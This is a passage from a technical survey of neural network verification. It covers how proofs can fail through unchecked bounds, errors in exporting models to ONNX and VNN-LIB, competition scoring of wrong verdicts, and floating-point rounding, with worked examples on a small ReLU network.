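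Similarly, the Imandra theorem assumes a query that already contains bounds for every neuron, which the verifier computed from the input box by interval arithmetic. With the faulty upper bound of 0.9 from the earlier example, the false property y ≤ 1.9 would have a certificate with a single leaf, because the left side of E3 is at most 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.9 = −0.1. A checker that uses the root bounds without checking them would accept this certificate. To catch the mistake, the checker would have to recompute the initial bounds or require a lemma for each of them. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem back to the user's original statement of the property.

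Linear relaxations are a bigger gap, since the fastest verifiers depend on them. Isac and colleagues explain that they are harder to support because the certificate must also prove that each relaxation contains the function it replaces. For ReLU, the two-case argument proves this for every triangle relaxation, so a checker would only have to verify the numbers in each line. The proofs for sigmoid, tanh and softmax need facts about exponentials, which can't be established with multipliers for linear inequalities. Marabou produces no proofs for these functions.

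Some newer verifiers give only probabilistic guarantees, for instance that a property holds with at least a stated probability. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* warns that these verifiers will face the same question of trust, and that their certificates will require formal libraries for probability theory. Elboher and colleagues found in 2025 that even most verifiers that promise certainty output no formal proof with their verdicts.

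## Do the constraints describe the network that was trained?

A certificate proves a property of the formula that the solver received. Several programs translate the trained network to produce that formula, and if one of them changes the function the network computes, a correct proof may be about the wrong network.

Researchers usually train networks in PyTorch, a Python library in which a model is a program. They then export the model to ONNX, a file format that stores a network as a graph of operations such as matrix products and ReLUs. A second file, in the VNN-LIB format, contains the input box and the property. The verifier builds its formula from these two files.

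### How a translation can change the function

Many of the mistakes are ordinary programming errors. George and colleagues mention wrong padding, mixed-up axes and models left in training mode. A program can still run with any of these errors, and the verifier then certifies a different network from the one intended.

Some layers work differently during training and afterwards. Batch normalization, for example, shifts and rescales each pre-activation. It subtracts the mean of the current batch during training and a stored mean in evaluation mode. Suppose the example network had such a layer before its ReLUs, with a stored mean of 0 and no rescaling, but the exported file contained a batch mean of 0.5. The file would compute ReLU(z1 − 0.5) + ReLU(z2 − 0.5), which never exceeds 1.5 on the square. A verifier could correctly prove y ≤ 1.6 for the file, although the network in use reaches 2.

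Tracing exporters run the program once on a sample input and record the operations it performs. If the program contains an "if", they record only the branch the sample took. A program that returns x for positive x and −x otherwise computes the absolute value, but a trace made with x = 0.5 contains only "return x". A verifier given this trace would prove that the output is at most 0.5 for inputs from −1 to 0.5, but the program returns 1 for x = −1.

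An ONNX file names its operations, but their definitions are in a numbered operator set and can change from one set to the next. Before set 13, Softmax by default normalized over everything after the first axis together, and since then the default has been to normalize along the last axis only. If one input has four equal scores arranged in two rows of two, the old rule gives each score a weight of 0.25 and the new rule gives each a weight of 0.5. A verifier that ignores the set number can therefore bound the wrong function.

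A convolutional layer slides a small filter across an image and needs values for the places just beyond the edge. If the filter averages three neighbouring pixels and every pixel is 0.9, the first output is 0.6 when the layer pads the image with zeros and 0.9 when it repeats the edge pixel.

Libraries also store the axes of an image in different orders, so a converter may have to rearrange the inputs. If it wrongly swaps x1 and x2 in the example network, z2 becomes x2 − x1. On the box −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0, the swapped network's output never exceeds 1, so a verifier would prove y ≤ 1.1, although the original network gives y = 2 at (1, 0). On the original square, both networks have the range [0, 2], so comparing ranges there would not reveal the mistake.

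Sometimes people deliberately change the network because verifiers can't handle the original. Ladner and colleagues describe two problem sets made this way. A learned database index normally consists of many small networks, the first of which chooses which one runs next. Verifiers had trouble with this choice, so the people who proposed the problem set trained one larger network instead. In a set of image transformers, the proposers replaced one kind of normalization with another. These are reasonable test problems, but a proof about the replacement network doesn't apply to the original system.

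### A box in the wrong units

Most programs normalize their inputs before passing them to the network. Suppose the inputs of the example network come from two sensor readings, p1 and p2, and the program computes x = (p − 0.5)/0.25 for each. The user wants to know what happens when both readings are within 0.2 of 0.5. But the exported file starts after the normalization, and the user writes a box of radius 0.2 around the normalized centre, 0:

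| | Intended box | Box in the property file |
|---|---|---|
| Readings p1 and p2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Network inputs x1 and x2 | −0.8 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| True range of y | [0, 1.6] | [0, 0.4] |
| Is y ≤ 0.5 true? | no | yes |

An exact verifier proves y ≤ 0.5, and its certificate passes every check. But the readings (0.7, 0.5), which the user meant to include, give y = 1.6.

The same mistake can make a robustness result for photographs worthless. With a radius of 2/255 and the same divisor of 0.25, a box applied after normalization lets each colour value change by at most half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Stored colour values are whole numbers, so the box contains no stored image except the original.

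The simplest remedy is to make the normalization part of the network. It is an affine map, x = 4p − 2, so it merges with the first layer:

- z1 = 4·p1 + 4·p2 − 4
- z2 = 4·p1 − 4·p2

The user can then write the box in sensor units. It also helps to run the complete original program on a few inputs from the intended box, including its corners and edges, and compare the outputs with the verifier's bounds. Here, testing the readings (0.7, 0.5) would reveal the mistake. This check can miss errors that affect only other inputs.

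### What VNN-LIB 2.0 settles

The first version of VNN-LIB left much of a property file's meaning to convention. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, identify four gaps:

- It had no formal grammar, so verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language.
- It allowed only one network with one input and one output. People who wanted to compare two networks had to merge them into one file, which was then no longer the file they deployed.
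- It had no way to specify whether the verifier should calculate with real or floating-point numbers.
- It had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical question. Without one, nobody could prove that a verifier answered the right question.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025. After a line with the version number, the query for y ≤ 2.5 in the example network looks like this:

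```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(assert (>= X[0,0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0,0] 2.5))
```

The declarations give the type and shape of each array. Version 1 numbered the inputs in one flat list, while an index such as X[0,1] gives a position along each axis. The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, even though the program that runs it uses floating-point arithmetic.

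The last line is the negated property, as in the earlier queries. Without the negation, a false property can appear to be proved. For example, y ≤ −1 is false for every input, so a user who forgets to negate it gets the answer "unsatisfiable", which normally means "proved".

A query is satisfiable if some value of X makes all the assertions true, with Y computed from X by the model. How the model computes Y is not formally defined, because ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of ONNX, but it had announced no release date by 2026.

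Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to what they call a network theory, which lists what any model format must supply, including its number types, a way to check a model's input and output shapes, and the function that each model computes. In practice, each ONNX operator set corresponds to one network theory. The verifier reads the set's number from the model file and must report an error if a query combines models with different sets. A new release of ONNX then needs a new network theory but no new version of VNN-LIB. They also wrote the whole definition in the proof assistant Agda to check that its parts are consistent.

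This defines what a query means once the model's meaning is defined. The model's meaning still depends on ONNX's informal documentation and on whether the exporter converted the trained network correctly.

Type checking catches some translation errors, such as a query that declares an image with shape [3,32,32] when the model expects [32,32,3]. It misses an exchange of height and width in a square image, because the shape stays the same. It would also accept the box in the sensor example, because the types carry no units. Verifiers match declared inputs to the model's inputs by order instead of by name. Roy and colleagues chose this so that queries would still work if the names inside a model file changed, but it also means that the check misses an exchange of two inputs with the same shape.

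Version 2.0 also lets a query declare several networks, or the same network twice. For instance, to prove that an output never falls as an input rises, a verifier must compare two runs of the same network. If the query marks the copies as equal, the verifier can reuse bounds from one for the other.

The new format spread quickly. In the 2026 verification competition, every problem set in the main track came with a version 2.0 file, and verifiers fell back on version 1 when the newer file contained something they didn't support. Daggitt's team provides free parsers, which it found to be 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing verifiers. Sharing a parser also removes a source of disagreement between tools.

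### One graph for running and proving

TorchLean (George et al., ICML 2026) is meant to avoid the export. The user writes the network in Lean, in a style close to PyTorch's, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of operations with one mathematical definition. The parts of TorchLean that run the network, compute gradients, bound outputs and check certificates all refer to this graph.

TorchLean can evaluate the graph on single numbers or on intervals. Both calculations use the same nodes, so they must handle padding and the order of the axes in the same way. The shape of each array is part of its type, and Lean rejects a program whose shapes don't fit together.

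Not everything in TorchLean has a proof. TorchLean's *Verification*, a chapter of its manual, distinguishes what Lean has proved, what it checks for each case and what users have to assume:

| Status | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Proved | Interval bounds contain every value the graph can produce, for supported operations; the compiled evaluator agrees with the graph's definition, for supported programs |
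| Checked case by case | Linear bounds in a certificate from another verifier, with the slopes and splits it chose |
| Assumed | Code for graphics processors; the processor's own floating-point arithmetic; results from outside tools that Lean doesn't recompute |

To check a certificate with linear bounds, Lean recomputes each node's bounds from those of earlier nodes and compares them with the certificate. If the certificate treats a ReLU as active, Lean also checks that the lower bound on its pre-activation is at least 0. If every node passes and the graph contains only supported operations, a theorem extends the result to the whole graph. The search that chose the splits runs outside Lean, so a claim about the full input box also needs evidence that the cases cover the box.

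For the 30 digit-classifier problems mentioned earlier, George and colleagues report which results came from Lean itself:

| Method | Where it ran | Problems proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Lean | 0 | 6.05 |
| CROWN | Lean | 6 | 22.60 |
| CROWN with adjustable slopes | Lean | 6 | 14.21 |
| α-CROWN | outside Lean, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.39 |
| α-CROWN | outside Lean, graphics processor | 13 | 7.67 |

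So Lean confirmed at most 6 of the 30. External results are only candidates until Lean has replayed their bounds. Even the 6 depend on more than Lean, because a Python script first converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into a format TorchLean can read. This brings back the translation step that TorchLean was designed to remove. The checker also used the processor's floating-point numbers for speed, and Lean cannot reason about those.

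In an easier test, with a purely linear digit classifier, the checker confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 images at a radius of 0.02, taking about 0.03 milliseconds per check. The classifier labelled 349 of the 360 images correctly. Running everything inside Lean is much slower. One stage of training a controller took about 1,212 seconds with TorchLean's exact model of 32-bit arithmetic and 0.015 seconds with PyTorch.

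Another way to avoid the export is to verify the code that runs the network, using tools made for ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such tools on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 weights. The tools often gave wrong answers and could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Most people who verify networks still depend on exported files.

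### Testing verifiers without a second proof

A verifier can test its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs. If a neuron's value falls outside its computed bounds, the verifier has a bug. This test would catch the missing swap in the earlier bounding rule. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, includes such a check, but the organisers still counted 10 incorrect results against it.

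Comparing verifiers can reveal bugs that such tests miss, since one tool's counterexample refutes another's proof. But a false proof goes unnoticed when no verifier finds a counterexample, which is most likely on the hardest problems.

Researchers therefore plant counterexamples themselves, as in SoundnessBench, mentioned earlier. A simple way to hide one in the example network is to add a third neuron to the output:

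- a3 = ReLU(−3000·x1 − 3000·x2 − 5997)
- y = a1 + a2 + a3

The new neuron is positive only in a tiny triangle at the corner (−1, −1), and it reaches 3 at the corner itself. The property y ≤ 2.5 is therefore false. But the triangle fills only one eight-millionth of the square, so random sampling will almost certainly miss it. An attack that follows the slope of y succeeds only if it starts inside the triangle, because outside it the slope is either zero or leads away from the corner. A verifier that relied on such an attack would report the property as proved.

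The 2026 version of SoundnessBench has 60 problems for two networks, some with planted counterexamples. Other problem sets are much worse at exposing false proofs. One set, for image transformers, leaves out most inputs for which an attack succeeded, and its proposers warn that the remaining problems may not reveal unsound verifiers. In a set that uses photographs in 100 classes, about 18 percent of the problems have known counterexamples, which the proposers deliberately kept.

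### How the competition catches wrong answers

Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered the competition in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. The main track had 16 problem sets and the extended track had 9. The following year there were 13 tools, with 24 problem sets in the main track and 6 in the extended track.

Both competitions used the scoring described earlier, with 10 points for a correct answer and −150 for an incorrect one, so a tool gains by guessing only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. In both years the organisers ran the network themselves on the input from each counterexample, using a standard program called ONNX Runtime, and ignored the outputs that the tools had listed.

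Before 2026 they also allowed a small tolerance, so two opposite answers could both be accepted as correct. The property y ≤ 2 is true for the example network. But if the tolerance admits x1 = 1.00001, which is just outside the box, then y = 2.00002 counts as a violation. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would score.

In 2026 a counterexample's input had to lie within the box, with no tolerance. If the output that ONNX Runtime computed from it also violated the property with no tolerance, the counterexample was valid and the organisers penalised any tool that had reported a proof. If the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received its points, but the organisers did not penalise those that had reported a proof.

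Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in the main track in 2026:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Final place |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 4 |
| nnenum | 58 | 11 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 9 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 12 |
| CORA | 1 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |

The other five tools had no incorrect results. These counts include reported violations without a valid counterexample, so they overstate how often verifiers prove false properties. Agate's developer blames a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, because Agate had 46 incorrect results on the ACAS Xu networks, where the best tools found 47 properties to be false. Agate probably found most of these violations but wrote out the wrong inputs.

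The penalty is also limited, because mistakes on one set of problems don't reduce the score on another. On a set of image generators, SobolBox answered 19 problems correctly and 2 incorrectly, for a total of 190 − 300 = −110 points, which the organisers raised to 0. This limit helps explain how NeuralSAT finished fourth with 94 incorrect results.

A false proof earns 10 points if no other tool finds a valid counterexample. This is true even when a counterexample was planted, unless the organisers use the known answers in scoring, which they list as an idea for future competitions. Their longer-term goal is to require a certificate with every proof.

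### Why agreement between tools is weak evidence

If two verifiers made mistakes independently, each on one problem in 100, both would be wrong on the same problem about once in 10,000. If half of each verifier's mistakes instead came from code they share, both would be wrong on the same problem at least once in 200, or 50 times as often.

Verification tools often share code. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple both compute their bounds with auto_LiRPA, so even when they agree on a proof, a bug in that library could have made both wrong. Another entrant, n2v, is a Python version of the older tool NNV, from the same research group. Bright has its own code but implements published methods that α,β-CROWN also uses, so a mistake in the mathematics would affect both tools, while a programming error in one would not affect the other.

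Vibecheck was the runner-up in 2026. Its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track without an incorrect result. That makes it useful for checking another verifier's results, although it too uses α-CROWN-style slope optimisation.

All the tools in the competition read the same ONNX files, and ONNX Runtime uses those files to check the counterexamples. If someone had exported a network in training mode, the verifiers could all agree and their counterexamples could pass the check, but the verdicts would be about the wrong function. Only comparing the ONNX file with the original PyTorch program could reveal the error.

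## Does a proof over real numbers hold for the program that runs?

Even if the exported file matches the trained network, most of the proofs described so far are about a function on real numbers. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits and round the result of almost every operation. This can undermine a proof in two separate places:

- The verifier rounds while it computes its bounds, so a bound may come out slightly too narrow.
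- The deployed network rounds while it computes its output, so the output may differ from the one the proof describes.

Even if a verifier made no rounding errors, its proof would be about the network computed over real numbers. The deployed program still rounds, so the proof might not hold for it.

### What rounding does to a sum

Single precision, the default format in PyTorch, keeps 24 significant binary digits. Every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) fits, but 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits. Its neighbours 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 are equally close, and the standard rule for ties picks 2²⁴. Evaluated from left to right, the sum

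2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

is therefore 0 in single precision. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts first, as in (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1. The result depends on both the number format and the order of the operations.

Each rounding changes a result by at most a fraction u of its size, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision, 2⁻⁵³ in double and 2⁻¹¹ in half. For results very close to zero, the bound needs a tiny extra term. In the sum above, the rounding error is small compared with 2²⁴, but the two large numbers cancel, leaving an error as large as the answer.

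Rounding can also break a property that holds for all real numbers. Over the reals, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that its single-precision version can decrease. The result is 0.9375 at x = 15 but about 0.9374999 at x ≈ 15.0000029, because the denominator rounds up by enough to outweigh the increase in x.

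### Rounding the verifier's bounds outward

Suppose the exact upper bound on a neuron is 2²⁴ + 1 and the verifier works in single precision. Ordinary rounding gives 2²⁴, which is too low, so the stored bound is unsound even if someone has proved the bounding rule correct over the real numbers.

Outward rounding prevents this. After every operation, the verifier rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic defines both rounding directions. For the sum above, outward rounding gives:

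| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2²⁴ + 1 | 2²⁴ | 2²⁴ + 2 |
| subtract 2²⁴ | 0 | 2 |

The exact result, 1, lies inside the final interval. The earlier soundness proof still works, because lowering a valid lower bound or raising a valid upper bound keeps it valid.

The limits of the input box need the same treatment. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the nearest single-precision number is about 0.1000000015. If an input's lower limit is 0.1 and the verifier stores this number instead, it leaves the values between the two unchecked.

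Linear relaxations require more careful rounding. For a ReLU with input bounds l = −1 and u = 2, the upper bound is a ≤ (2/3)(z + 1). If the verifier stores the slope as 0.6666666, the bound at z = 2 is 1.9999998, below the true output of 2. Rounding the slope up works here because z + 1 is never negative. During back-substitution, however, a coefficient may multiply a quantity that can have either sign, and then neither rounding up nor rounding down is safe. The verifier can instead keep the rounded coefficient and add the largest possible effect of the rounding error to the constant term.

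Outward rounding is an old technique, but few neural network verifiers use it throughout. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. One obstacle is that repeatedly switching the rounding direction slows down an ordinary processor, as Tsao and Talbot explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026. The verifier PyRAT rounds outward on ordinary processors, but its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

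### Exact fractions

A verifier can avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction, as the Imandra proof checker does, but the numerators and denominators grow longer with each multiplication. According to Murray, the certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote in Dafny takes tens of hours to bound how much the first layer of a colour-photograph classifier can stretch its input.

Murray moved the slowest part of this calculation to double precision, derived a limit on its rounding error and added that limit to the result. The calculation for the whole network then took 19.5 seconds. The bounds were still sound, and for each layer they agreed with the exact calculation to within 4 parts in 100 billion. For most of a verifier's work, it is therefore better to keep track of rounding error than to avoid it with exact arithmetic.

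Exact fractions are more practical for checking a finished result. alabsystems' *ny*, an open-source verifier, computes bounds in floating point and carries limits on the rounding error through to the verdict. It also does this on graphics processors, after testing at startup that the processor follows the IEEE standard. For fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons, it can then recompute the CROWN bound in exact fractions and write a certificate for a separate checker. Its developer calls it research software, and the competition scores in its documentation are projections, not official results.

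### Solvers that accept small violations

Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers usually calculate in floating point and accept a solution that violates a constraint by up to a small tolerance, often about one millionth. If this produces a false counterexample, running the network on it reveals the error, and the only harm is wasted time.

The tolerance is more dangerous when the verifier uses the solver to compute bounds. When maximizing y in the example network, a solver might stop at 1.999999 because any further improvement seems too small to matter. A verifier that uses this number as an upper bound will prove the false property y ≤ 1.9999995. If the number is a bound on a hidden neuron, every later constraint that uses it may also be wrong.

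The multipliers described earlier for certificates offer a remedy, because even imperfect multipliers give a valid bound. The verifier can recompute the bound from the solver's approximate multipliers, using outward rounding or exact fractions. The failed leaves in Marabou's certificates show that unchecked multipliers are not always good enough.

Tsao and Talbot compared the commercial solver Gurobi with IBEX, a solver that rounds intervals outward, on six equations with sines and cosines. Three of the six values in Gurobi's solution lay outside the intervals that IBEX found to contain the true values. The gaps were only a few hundred-trillionths, and the test didn't involve a neural network, so it confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate but doesn't show that the errors would change a verification result.

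Two papers from 2021 showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's verdict wrong. Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues presented networks that a complete verifier wrongly declared robust (*Fooling a complete neural network verifier*). Jia and Rinard found inputs that refuted the robustness proofs of two verifiers (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*).

### A solver built on rounded intervals

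Tsao and Talbot's own tool, JET, uses a technique from constraint programming. It gives every variable an interval and narrows the intervals by applying each constraint both forwards and backwards. To prove y ≤ 2.5 for the example network, such a solver assumes y ≥ 2.5 and looks for a contradiction:

1. Forward interval bounds put a1 and a2 in [0, 2]. Since a1 = y − a2, a1 is at least 0.5, and so is a2.
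2. Both ReLUs are therefore active, with z1 and z2 at least 0.5. As x2 equals both z1 − x1 and x1 − z2, it lies in [−0.5, 0.5].
3. Now z1 and z2 are at most 1.5. Repeating the first step with this limit shows that a1 and a2 are at least 1.
4. Repeating the second step gives x2 = 0. Then z1 and z2 are at most 1, so y is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5.

Ordinary interval bounds, which are computed only forwards, give y ≤ 4. Here the backward steps recover the lost dependency without splitting a ReLU. JET rounds outward at every step, so it never discards a real solution. When the intervals stop shrinking, it halves the widest input interval and tries again. It returns "unknown" if a box narrower than one millionth remains undecided.

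The researchers tested JET on nine of the competition's networks that encode logic formulas. Each tool had five minutes per problem, and they switched off the attacks that usually find counterexamples:

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, either processor | 8 | 0 | 1 |
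| PyRAT, ordinary processor, outward rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either processor | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs, but the experiment doesn't show that rounding caused every one, and NeuralSAT answered eight problems correctly without controlling its rounding. α,β-CROWN's wrong answers came from its default search. It made no mistakes on this problem set in the 2025 competition, where it used special settings that combined attacks with a mixed-integer solver. JET was sound in this small test but could solve only the smallest problems. Its constraints also describe the real-valued network, so even a perfect run doesn't check the deployed program's rounding.

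### When the order of operations changes

A deployed network computes long sums, and the order in which it adds the terms is often unknown. A graphics processor splits a sum among many threads and then combines the partial results. A library may use any of several algorithms for the same convolution, and some processors multiply and add in one step, which rounds once instead of twice. An ONNX file doesn't specify the order of addition, the convolution algorithm, or whether the processor combines multiplication and addition.

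Outward-rounded intervals give different results for the earlier sum, depending on the order and precision:

| Calculation | Interval | Contains the real result, 1? | Contains the single-precision result, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ in single precision | [0, 2] | yes | yes |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 in single precision | [1, 1] | yes | no |
| either order in double precision | [1, 1] | yes | no |

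Szász and colleagues give the general rule in their 2025 paper on deployed networks. Interval bounds always contain the output computed over real numbers. They also contain the deployed program's output if the verifier follows the program's order of operations, but they are not guaranteed to when that order can vary. The verifier must also round at the precision the program uses, as the last row shows, because bounds computed at higher precision can exclude the program's output.

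They then tested existing verifiers on digit classifiers they had designed to work normally in one computing environment and fail in another. The environments differed in precision or in the order of additions. They ran ten verifier configurations on 100 MNIST images, and all ten failed in the precision case and in the hardest ordering case. In the environments that triggered the failure, the networks' accuracy fell from 98.11 percent to 0.11 percent.

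The result shows that someone who supplies a network can hide a fault that today's verifiers miss. The researchers built these networks to fail, so the result is not evidence of how often ordinary networks fail this way.

### Fixing the order

The most direct remedy is to fix the precision and order of every operation in both the deployed program and the verifier. Outward-rounded intervals then contain the program's actual output. However, the program may have to give up the fastest library routines, and a new processor or library version may require a new proof.

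One way to do this is to verify the network's source code, since the order is explicit in the code, but the tools aren't ready. On the 912 problems mentioned earlier, the eight software verifiers in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gave a correct verdict 11 percent of the time on average and an incorrect one 3 percent of the time. Giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh made no visible difference.

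### Error terms that cover every order

A verifier can also allow for every possible order at once. For a sum of n products, counting the bias as one of them, a standard result of numerical analysis limits the difference between the computed and the exact value to

γₙ · (|w1·v1| + … + |wn·vn|), where γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1.

For small errors, γₙ is about n·u. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies networks that a language model writes from a specification, uses γₙ as its limit because it holds for any order of summation, with or without combined multiply-and-add steps. This assumes that no number overflows (becomes too large for the format).

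For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, n is 3 and the absolute values add up to just over 2²⁵, so the limit is about 6. The computed result must therefore lie roughly between −5 and 7, a range that includes both 0 and 1. The range is wide because the limit is based on the absolute values of the terms, which don't cancel as the terms themselves do.

Later layers inherit errors from earlier ones. At each layer, *Spec2Weights* adds the new rounding error to the incoming errors, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For the example network this works out as follows:

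- In the first layer, each sum has two terms with absolute values of at most 1, so the error in z1 and z2 is at most about 2u · 2 = 4u.
- The ReLUs add no rounding error and don't increase the existing one.
- The output inherits 4u from each activation. Its own sum has two terms of at most 2 each, which adds about 2u · 4 = 8u.

The total is 16u, or slightly less than one millionth in single precision. An exact proof of y ≤ 2 over the reals therefore shows that the program's output never exceeds 2.000001, whatever order of operations it uses. The property y ≤ 2.5 thus also holds for the program. In half precision, the same calculation gives an error of about 0.008.

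George and colleagues use Lean to prove bounds on rounding error for whole computation graphs, but whether their model matches real hardware remains an open question.

### What the error terms cost

Murray applied error terms to the type of certifier that Tobler and colleagues had verified. That certifier requires every margin to exceed L·ε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz bound and ε the distance to certify. Murray's condition is stricter:

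computed margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within distance ε. Both are needed because L applies only to the real-valued network. In the deployed network, rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are. The proof therefore uses E₁ to bound the real margin from the computed one, L to bound the real margin at the other input, and E₂ to bound the computed margin there. Murray's method checks separately that no number overflows.

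Worst-case error terms are often far larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, the certifier can rerun the network in double precision and measure how far the two runs differ, which gives a smaller E₁. It can also use the sizes of the neurons' values in the double-precision run to help reduce E₂.

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each network classified correctly and each tool certified. It compares Murray's certifier with GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that adds a rounding term to each product:

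| Test data | Murray, rounding ignored | Murray, worst case | Murray, with measurements | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, rounding counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 characters) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |

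GPUPoly had an advantage in the comparison because it had to certify a smaller region around each input and Murray left out some of GPUPoly's rounding errors. GPUPoly still lost most of its certificates on two of the four networks because its error terms multiply from layer to layer, whereas Murray's certifier adds the error to the margin only once, at the end.

CIFAR-10 loses the most under both methods. With Murray's certifier, the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same hidden layers but loses less than one point, so the difference comes from the task rather than the size of the network. Rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, and a CIFAR-10 image is large compared with the tiny change to be certified.

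Both tools kept all their certificates in double precision but could certify nothing in half precision. In half precision, a sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has n·u = 1.5 (the number of terms times the unit roundoff), so the error limit exceeds the sum of the absolute values. This is a serious gap, since many accelerators are optimised for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats.

Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The proof assumes that arithmetic follows the IEEE standard, which TensorFlow does not always do. It replaces extremely small single-precision results with zero, which requires slightly larger error terms.

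Rounding error is also hard to bound across very deep networks. *TAO* (2025) computes limits on the rounding error of individual operations in large PyTorch models, so that people can compare results from different devices. It doesn't carry these limits through the network, calling this "impractical for deep models". It also uses thresholds measured on typical inputs, which help detect wrong results but don't prove anything about new inputs.

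### Encoding every bit

Quantized networks avoid floating-point arithmetic by calculating with small whole numbers, often of 8 bits, which saves memory and energy. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe each neuron in three steps:

- s = w1·v1 + … + wn·vn + b
- q = s/2ᵏ, rounded down to a whole number
- output = max(0, min(2ᴺ − 1, q))

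Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order doesn't matter as long as the sums fit in the available bits. An SMT solver can represent each number as a string of bits and encode all three steps exactly, so a proof applies to the program's own arithmetic.

A proof about the real-valued network would not be enough to verify the quantized network. Suppose two neurons each compute x/2 and the output adds the results. Over the reals, the output is always x. But when x = 3, each quantized neuron rounds 1.5 down to 1, so the output is 2.

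Encoding the rounded arithmetic exactly makes the problem harder to solve in practice. Rounding turns the ReLU into a staircase with a separate flat piece for each possible output, so splitting it into linear cases no longer works well. Henzinger and colleagues made the solver more than a thousand times faster, partly by first computing bounds to find which variables have only one possible value and how many bits the others need. Even so, such methods can verify only much smaller networks than real-valued verifiers can.

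Mixed-integer programming offers another exact encoding. If s and q are whole numbers, then "q is s/2ᵏ rounded down" means the same as

2ᵏ·q ≤ s ≤ 2ᵏ·q + 2ᵏ − 1.

In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the bit-level behaviour of quantized networks for a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver. Their method took about a tenth as long as bit-vector solvers on problems that both could solve.

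Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks against bit-level properties is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP and is probably larger, so quantization seems to make verification harder.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) corrects this reading by attributing the extra hardness to the language for stating properties, which can refer to individual bits. The proof also uses numbers that can be exponentially longer than the query, since a query can specify a length of a million bits in seven digits. If the precision is fixed, the problem is NP-complete for both linear and bit-level properties, like its real-valued counterpart. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why 8-bit networks are so difficult for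 current tools.

### Whether robust floating-point networks exist

Earlier theorems about what can be proved with interval bounds assume real arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that rounding imposes no limit of its own. For any target function rounded to floating-point values, some floating-point network has interval bounds that match the function's range exactly. The corresponding theorem for real numbers guarantees only that the bounds can be made as close to the range as desired. Floating-point bounds can be exact because a floating-point format contains finitely many numbers.

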